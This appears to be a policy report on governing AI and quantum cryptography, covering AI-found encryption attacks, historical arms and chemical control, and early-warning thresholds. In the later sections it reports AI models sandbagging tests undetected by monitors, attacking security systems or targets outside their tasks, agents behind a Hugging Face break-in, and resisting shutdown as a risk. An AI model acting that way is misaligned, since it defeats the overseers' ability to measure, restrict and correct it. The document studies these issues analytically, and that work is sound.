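Mosca's calculation assumes that the old encryption is secure until a quantum computer arrives and that the new encryption will be secure afterwards. In 2026, AI gave people reasons to doubt both assumptions.

In July 2026, an Anthropic model working with one researcher found an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a new American signature standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Because the work of breaking a key grows exponentially with its strength, a key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ operations to break would take about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery did no damage.

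AI has also made known attacks easier to carry out. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, and people using AI coding agents broke it twice in September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum, September 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits by having Claude adapt existing software to run on idle machines. Weis thinks many organisations with large fleets of AI chips could now break 1024-bit keys. RSA-2048 remains far out of reach for this method, but some old recordings of encrypted data that relied on 1024-bit keys may now be readable without a quantum computer.

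#### Doubts about the new standards

ML-KEM and the main new signature standard, ML-DSA, rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given location, which is very hard in so many dimensions. To save space and time, the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the company's statement that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

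The algorithm beats older attacks only on lattices far larger than those in use. As a toy example, suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 operations on a lattice of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power 16(log₂ *n*)². At size 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ operations and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴, so the new one is useless. At size 8,192, the new attack is faster, taking 2²⁷⁰⁴ operations compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ for the old one. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers estimated that the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the real standards.

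CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the transition, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old methods. It also recommends *hybrids*, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method protects data if ordinary computers can exploit an unexpected flaw in one of them. But the elliptic-curve method adds no protection once a capable quantum computer exists, so protecting against a quantum attack on lattice-based methods such as ML-KEM requires a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics.

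#### The undisclosed discovery

On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their transition, explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other companies backed the call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Britain's NCSC also backed it. Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research, and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to use it.

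The agencies did not describe the discovery. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three plausible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*: an attack that runs on ordinary computers, a better quantum algorithm, or better quantum error correction. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warning to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Times has since reported that the companies' models found a flaw in a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026).

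Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, had already inferred that elliptic curves were involved, partly from the older methods the NSA still allows as a stopgap. Wang's suspicion that the NSA had known of the weakness for years is speculative and hard to reconcile with Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new, unless the NSA kept the weakness secret from its closest ally.

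If ordinary computers are enough, *Z* is zero for anyone who knows the method and can afford to run it, so *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z* for every secret that relied on the affected version, however briefly it must be kept. Replacing the encryption would protect new messages but not those already recorded. This doesn't contradict the agencies' reassurance, because an attack can be too expensive to use widely but still worth paying for to read an ambassador's correspondence.

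Organisations can prepare for the next discovery without knowing what it will be. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) describes *agility*, the ability to swap one encryption method for another quickly, as the real measure of readiness. In Mosca's terms, agility shortens *Y* for every future replacement. An organisation that takes five years to replace a broken method goes on sending vulnerable messages for up to five years after the break, compared with up to a month if it can replace the method in a month.

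### A loss of secrets or a loss of governance

When an adversary reads a stolen archive, the government that owned it loses secrets but can still regulate quantum computers by licensing them, restricting their export and inspecting the companies that run them. Such controls are among the few protections left once an adversary has copied the data, because delaying its access to a machine gives secrets time to expire. In the earlier example, a machine in eight years exposes ten-year secrets sent in the past two years. If export controls delayed the machine to year 11, every ten-year secret sent so far would expire first. Export controls wouldn't work against a state that can build the machine itself, and such a state is also the most likely to have copied the data.

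A treaty against decrypting stolen data would be very hard to enforce, since a government could do it in secret on a machine it also used for legitimate research. Keeping attack methods secret is difficult too. Babbush and colleagues withheld their program for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and published only a mathematical proof that they had it. Żarski and colleagues note that by June, about three months later, other researchers had openly published a program that needed similar computing resources for its main step, and that by late July an open competition had produced better versions of that step. Export controls on quantum computers would not stop attacks that AI finds and ordinary computers can run, so limiting those attacks depends on governing AI.

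Losing secrets could still weaken a government. An adversary might learn its negotiating positions, identify its agents or blackmail its officials. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances, families and drug use. The government can never make that information secret again, but it went on making and enforcing laws.

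## Whether earlier technologies were governed after a late start

A government can lose something for good, as the United States did with its background-check records, and still be able to govern. History gives some evidence of how often that happens. Governments were late to control nuclear weapons, encryption software, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and missiles with several warheads. Each time, some outcome became impossible, and governments later had to settle for another.

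### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would run every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and license or inspect the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its raw materials at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. In December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

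Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that international ownership had much of a chance even before the Soviet test in 1949. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb, and Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably have failed, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or an American strike that stalled the Soviet programme. Several American generals favoured using force. An analyst who counts such a strike as a feasible policy might put the point of no return in 1949, while one who rules it out may conclude that there never was one, because no available policy would have worked.

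Governments later regained a good deal of control through weaker measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and committed its other members not to acquire them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If so, the Soviet bomb helped make the treaty possible, even though it had put an earlier agreement out of reach. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

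South Africa even dismantled its nuclear weapons. It had built six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after dismantling them, and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors checked its account by comparing the enrichment plant's records with the remaining uranium, which was possible because uranium is scarce and can be weighed. South African engineers still knew how to build a bomb, so the country could have started again, but it would have needed years and had to evade the inspectors.

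Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, but partial enforcement left thousands of warheads in the world and four nuclear-armed countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Encryption software

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

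The government also tried to keep access by promoting the Clipper chip in 1993, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave a spare key with the authorities. Few people wanted one, and a researcher soon found a way around the spare key. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

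A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to refuse the American export versions, and they had alternatives. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000, the United States let companies export most encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries.

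Within weeks of PGP's release, the government could probably no longer keep strong encryption from determined foreigners. The controls still had some effect for most of the decade because ordinary people used whatever encryption came with their software, which was often the weak version. Afterwards, police and intelligence agencies read messages by hacking phones or demanding data from companies, which works but costs more per person. If reading a weakly encrypted message costs $1 and hacking a phone costs $10,000, then $10 million covers ten million messages or a thousand phones. The agencies could still investigate suspects, but reading everyone's messages became harder.

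The export rules also did lasting damage. Many programs kept supporting the weak versions for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using them.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for over forty years, and refrigerators, spray cans and foams depended on them. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

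The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. That would not have been enough to stop CFCs from building up in the air. CFC-11, one of the most common, lasts about 50 years on average, so only about 2% of it disappears each year, and even halved emissions would have added more than that. Governments tightened the rules in 1990 and again in 1992. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct worked well here, since governments could agree on an inadequate rule and then improve it.

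CFCs were easier to control than encryption, partly because fairly few companies made them and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. A fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change. Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Governments gained control of the industry within about ten years of the treaty, but they had come too late to prevent the ozone hole. Even if all emissions of CFC-11 had stopped in 1996, about 55% of the gas then in the air would still be there today. A scientific assessment for the United Nations projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty.

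Anyone with the right instruments can detect violations of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s, American engineers developed missiles that could each drop several warheads on separate targets, known as MIRVs. MIRVs give an advantage to whichever side strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys only 500 silos. With three, it can destroy all 1,000 using 667 missiles and have 333 left.

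*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how a ban on missiles with multiple warheads became harder to reach. The United States first tested them on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had tested its land-based version seven times and planned 21 more tests over the following year. Satellites and radar could detect such tests from a distance, so a test ban could be verified without inspectors. But nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, and the Soviet Union rejected inspections. Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, wanted both countries to "stop where we are", but President Nixon forbade him to propose it.

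In April 1970 the United States offered a ban on testing and deployment, but with inspections. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a defence of the resulting agreements, presents this as a Soviet rejection of American efforts. Kieninger argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had designed the offer to fail, which can be true even if the Soviet Union did reject it.

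The United States finished testing that summer, so a test ban after that would have left it with a proven weapon and the Soviet Union without one. The Soviet Union began its own tests in 1973. The next year, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications "more thoughtfully", though Michael Krepon maintains in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that Kissinger and his colleagues had understood them perfectly well.

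Krepon thinks a test ban could have been monitored, and he blames the failure to reach one on leaders who wanted the weapons. But he also quotes Kissinger's aide William Hyland, who doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and the Soviet Union. The point of no return can also differ from person to person. Nixon could at least have tried for a ban until 1970, but Smith could do nothing without Nixon's consent and so may never have had a chance.

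Verification later improved because the politics changed. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads and set up a new verification system. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the combined arsenals fell by about a third within several years after it took effect. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the successor treaty, New START, in force from 2011, counted the actual number of warheads on each missile. Inspectors could check the count. By 2014 the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each.

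The recovery has proved fragile. New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that all 400 deployed American land-based missiles still carry a single warhead, but about half could carry three. Fully loading that half would double the number of warheads on land-based missiles to 800.

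### What made control possible

The table compares the four technologies with AI chips, model weights and quantum hardware. The entries are rough judgements, and those for the historical cases describe the period when governments were trying to gain control.

| Technology | Ease of copying | Producers | Substitutes | Visibility of harm | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hard | A few states | Conventional forces or a protector | Obvious after Hiroshima | Fairly good, with inspectors |
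| Encryption software | Almost free | Any good programmer | None that users would accept | Low | Almost impossible |
| CFCs | Needs a chemical plant | Dozens of companies | Available within years | Low until 1985, then high | Good, from air samples |
| MIRVs | Hard | Two states at first | More single-warhead missiles | None short of war | Good for tests, poor once deployed |
| AI chips | Very hard | A few factories | Weaker chips in larger numbers | Indirect | Good for large sites, poor for small stocks |
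| Model weights | Almost free | A few leading developers | Slightly weaker models | Varies, and an attack may stay hidden | Poor once copied |
| Quantum hardware | Very hard | A few dozen groups | None yet for breaking strong encryption | Low, since decryption can be secret | Fair while large machines are rare |

How easily a technology can be copied appears to matter most to whether governments can regain control of it. They did so where production needed a factory or a scarce material. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials, unevenly distributed around the world. AI chips fit that description fairly well, so restrictions on them could be loosened and later restored, though with some drawbacks. Model weights are much more like the encryption program PGP, but only a few companies can train a leading model, which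 gives governments a chance to act before release that they never had with encryption programs.

Quantum hardware, like nuclear technology, is hard to build, but its misuse could be far less visible. People around the world saw photographs of Hiroshima, but they would not see a stolen archive being decrypted. The ozone case suggests another approach. Substitutes reduced the need for CFCs in refrigerators, and post-quantum encryption reduces the threat that quantum computers pose to future messages. The new encryption cannot protect messages already copied, just as the substitutes could not remove CFCs already in the air.

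The history of MIRVs suggests that ease of verification alone is not enough to secure a ban. A ban would have been easiest to verify before 1970, but that was when the leading country least wanted one. AI companies and governments could miss a similar chance if they wait to limit a capability until one country has tested it and its rivals want to catch up.

### Research on technological restraint

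These cases are all well known, so they may give a distorted picture. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often states and companies have held back, because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than things nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller planned bombs about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but they were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust". Treaties ended the weather modification that the United States had tried during the Vietnam War. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

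Some of these cases may not be restraint, since a state that drops a weapon because it would not work has given up nothing. Maas accepts this but argues that people also make the opposite mistake of assuming afterwards that an abandoned technology must have been unworkable. He finds a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

The nuclear figures are the most useful because they include the failures. Maas reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten states have built a bomb, so 68–74% of the programmes stopped before producing one. That record is impressive if the aim is to limit how many countries have the bomb, but it would be poor if a single success were enough for disaster. If each of 35 programmes had an independent 70% chance of stopping, the chance of all of them stopping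 would be about four in a million. Restraint by most developers helps much less with model weights, because one company can publish a model that everyone else can copy.

Maas does not expect restraint over AI to be easy. Restraint was easier with technologies that took a long time to build, earned nothing during development, belonged to one institution or repelled the public. AI companies compete with one another and sell products at every stage of development. Public opposition could still grow, but the other conditions are hard to create.

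### How far the record can be trusted

Four cases are too few to establish how often control is lost for good. Even if they were a random sample, finding no permanent loss among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of loss as high as 53% in the next case. They are also not random, since they are cases that historians have studied closely. Maas's list is much longer, but he compiled it by looking for restraint, so it can't show how common restraint is.

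The evidence also comes only from a world that survived. If a nuclear war had destroyed civilisation in 1962, nobody would now be citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success. The record therefore leaves out the worst possible failures, which makes governance look better than it was. Leaving out the forgotten technologies that Maas describes has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

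AI may also be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating, which makes limits easier to accept. They see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments that traditional arms control suits general AI badly, and proposals for new arrangements such as a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses.

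None of the four technologies could resist control by itself. PGP spread because people copied it, and a warhead stays where its owner puts it. Living things are a closer precedent for AI. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released thousands of their offspring in Queensland to eat beetles. The toads have since spread across much of northern Australia, and nobody has found a way to remove them. They spread without a plan, whereas a capable AI system might have one, but the system would also depend on data centres, which could make it easier to control.

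The four cases support the view that a late start leaves governments with a harder, second-best policy more than the view that it permanently ends their ability to govern. Each time, governments permanently lost one outcome, such as a world without Soviet bombs or an undamaged ozone layer, but then found another policy that achieved part of what they had wanted. This is reasonably good evidence that chips and quantum hardware could still be governed after a late start, because they are hard to make and can be seized or switched off. The evidence is weaker for model weights. American officials never regained control of PGP, and the second-best policy was acceptable because widespread strong encryption turned out to be quite safe, whereas widespread copies of a catastrophically dangerous model might not be.

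## Whether the threshold would be recognised in time

A government can avoid a late start only if it notices that time is running out. Some losses of control are easy to date, such as Moonshot's publication of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A point of no return for governing AI as a whole would be harder to see because, under the formal definition, it depends on how well every available policy would work if started today, and nobody can observe that. People can only watch for things likely to come shortly before it, such as a dangerous capability or a large stock of untracked chips.

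Barnett, who listed fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, thinks none of them comes with a reliable warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could start developing catastrophically dangerous AI on its own. Nobody can predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, miss important abilities, and nobody can convert a score into a level of risk. Governments may therefore learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. He wants them to act early and to require AI companies to report capabilities and incidents. Governments could also station permanent inspectors at the companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants.

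These gaps in knowledge aren't equally serious. Someone who specifies the model they fear and assumes a level of training efficiency can estimate how many chips it would take to train it. It is much harder to know what an untrained model will be able to do, because developers find that out by training it.

Irving argues that people will have to act before they settle their basic disagreements about AI, and shouldn't let those disagreements take over urgent discussions. A toy calculation shows why the disagreements could last. Suppose one person puts the chance of disaster at 5% and another at 90%, and both then see an incident that is twenty times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The first should raise their estimate to 51% and the second to 99%. They still disagree about the risk, but may now agree about what to do. Whether Irving's point matters for policy therefore depends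 on how high a probability a government needs before it acts.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for general signs that a system is about to change abruptly. The best known is *critical slowing down*, which Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. As a system nears a threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A ball in a steep bowl, for example, rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually a small push sends it over the edge. Someone who can't see the bowl can still measure how long the ball takes to return.

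Suppose half of any disturbance remains after a month. If the system weakens until 90% remains after a month, a disturbance takes almost seven months to fall by half. If 99% remains, it takes almost six years. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so random variation also grows, to about twice its original size in the 90% case and six times in the 99% case.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested whether a whole lake would show warning signs before its food web changed. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake dominated by smaller fish, and compared it with a lake they left alone. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

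The method is hard to apply to societies. It requires a system that keeps returning to roughly the same state, and AI is changing the state to which an economy or a government would return. It also requires a lot of data. If half of a disturbance remains after each year, twenty yearly observations can only show that the share is between about 10% and 90%. The signal may also fail if one large push causes the change, as a new AI model could. The superintelligence MIRI describes would give no warning of this kind if it went from harmless to uncontrollable in a few weeks.

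False alarms are a further problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, used simulations to show that researchers who study only systems that collapsed can mistake the effects of chance for a warning signal. Suppose 2% of systems are close to collapse, and a signal appears in 80% of those and 10% of the others. A system that shows the signal then has only a 14% chance of being close to collapse.

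The idea suits the gradual view better, because institutions do suffer repeated shocks, and people can time their recoveries. OpenAI's staff took about two months in 2026 to understand what their own agents were doing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. These are only targets, but if AI companies published their actual times, an increase with each generation of models would be a warning.

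### How company thresholds work

AI companies mostly rely on tripwires, which are capability levels at which they have promised to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological one without people |
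| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough.

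OpenAI sets thresholds for an area only if it can measure the relevant capabilities. This is sensible for a tripwire, but it leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. The 2025 framework has no threshold for a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, which is the capability closest to a hard point of no return. OpenAI listed it as a subject for research instead.

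A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement in either of two ways. One is to produce an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist. The other is to speed up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months, so that an advance that once took 20 weeks takes four. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made over four such advances, or about 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could be sure that the model had passed this second test. A company that waited for this evidence would therefore recognise the threshold well after crossing it.

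A model can also pass a threshold without anybody finding out. Bilge (2026) argues in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, that tests can show that a capability exists but not that it is absent. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence, and at that rate an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed. The calculation also assumes that the model is trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nobody has shown that Astra does this unprompted, but once a model can do it, tests become a less reliable way to detect that it has passed a threshold.

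### What OpenAI did in August 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this followed tests over the previous few days. The company tightened security and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, but let other work continue.

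| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out a Critical rating |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The tripwire partly worked. OpenAI recognised the capability before release, announced it within a day and delayed some of its work. The UK AI Security Institute's later results on simulated networks support the rating. However, the warning came after the model existed, which is too late for Barnett, who wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. The tripwire also didn't cause the clearest interruption, a two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as a response to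 the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. Astra was the first model rated Critical, so the agents responsible for the break-in did their damage below that threshold.

Bilge points out that the framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. Read literally, the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could say it has done so. The rule's main weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, whether Astra meets the standard and when to release it. The company can also change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI may have good reasons to revise it, having learned a lot about these models since 2023, but outsiders can't rely on a threshold that a company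 may move just as a model reaches it.

It is also unclear who was making the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A company that doesn't trust itself to notice danger can require evidence of safety instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.) Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a detailed argument of the kind aviation and nuclear companies have to make. Under this approach, uncertainty about safety is a reason not to proceed. OpenAI admits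 it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, so for now someone still has to judge how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### Indicators that disagree

If AI takes over AI research, the pace of progress could change quickly, so a speed-up would be one of the most useful warnings. Experts have disagreed for some time about whether one is under way. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes some observers who saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign of full automation and others who saw only better software tools.

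The evidence from autumn 2026 hasn't settled whether the threshold would be recognised in time. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The latest model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

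*TasteVal*, published the same month, found evidence to the contrary. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

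These findings can all be true, because they measure different things. Better selection of experiments helps less if something else causes the delay. The index can also rise steadily while research speeds up. If each step up the index takes 25% more work than the last, and AI lets researchers do 25% more work in the same time, the index rises at the same rate as before. In that case, progress would slow down without AI.

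Google DeepMind's statements are hard to reconcile. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was describing AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker condition than AI that builds them alone. An executive also has an incentive to make the company's progress sound impressive. The October report deserves more weight because it included figures, though the situation could have changed since.

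Tests of behaviour conflict as well. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol. Both organisations ran the models in simulations without the usual safeguards. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident and had worked on making Astra respect restrictions, so Astra may have done best in the sort of situation its developers had in mind. Somebody who saw only one of these results would think the evidence was more consistent than it is.

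In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not show how far companies have automated AI research. They propose also measuring the effects of automation, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether oversight can keep pace. One useful measure of this kind is the share of code changes that need a person. If it fell from 88% to 20% within a year, Narayanan's argument that people keep control by staying involved would look much weaker.

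Better measurements would also help OpenAI keep its own promises. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring that difference, which researchers can so far do only for particular skills.

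### Which way forecasters have erred

Accurate forecasts can give a government more notice than tests of existing models. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Experienced forecasters with good records did worst, along with the public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The experienced forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

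The dangerous error for a government that plans to act at the last moment is expecting the threshold later than it comes. The forecasting group Sentinel recently moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026). For a law that takes three years to pass, that revision alone moves the latest possible start from 2028 to 2025, which has already passed.

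The errors Todd counted don't show that the next forecasts will also be too slow. Forecasters have since shortened their timelines, perhaps by too much, and the errors aren't independent, since one unexpectedly good period for AI could explain most of them. The errors also concern capabilities and revenue, and forecasts that are accurate about what AI can do may not accurately predict when people will lose the ability to govern it. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, for example, were largely right about the technology but largely wrong about society.

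### The value of keeping an option open

Governments may have to decide without a reliable signal or forecast. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined whether to develop a natural area. They showed that a choice that can't be undone should face a higher standard than one that can, even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk.

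Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. The valley's average value is 9, so a government that has to decide today should build the dam. But if it can wait a year and find out what the valley is worth, it can build the dam if the answer is 0 and keep the valley if the answer is 18, which gives an average of 14. The extra 4 is the *option value* of not flooding the valley, and it justifies waiting even if the delay loses 3 in value.

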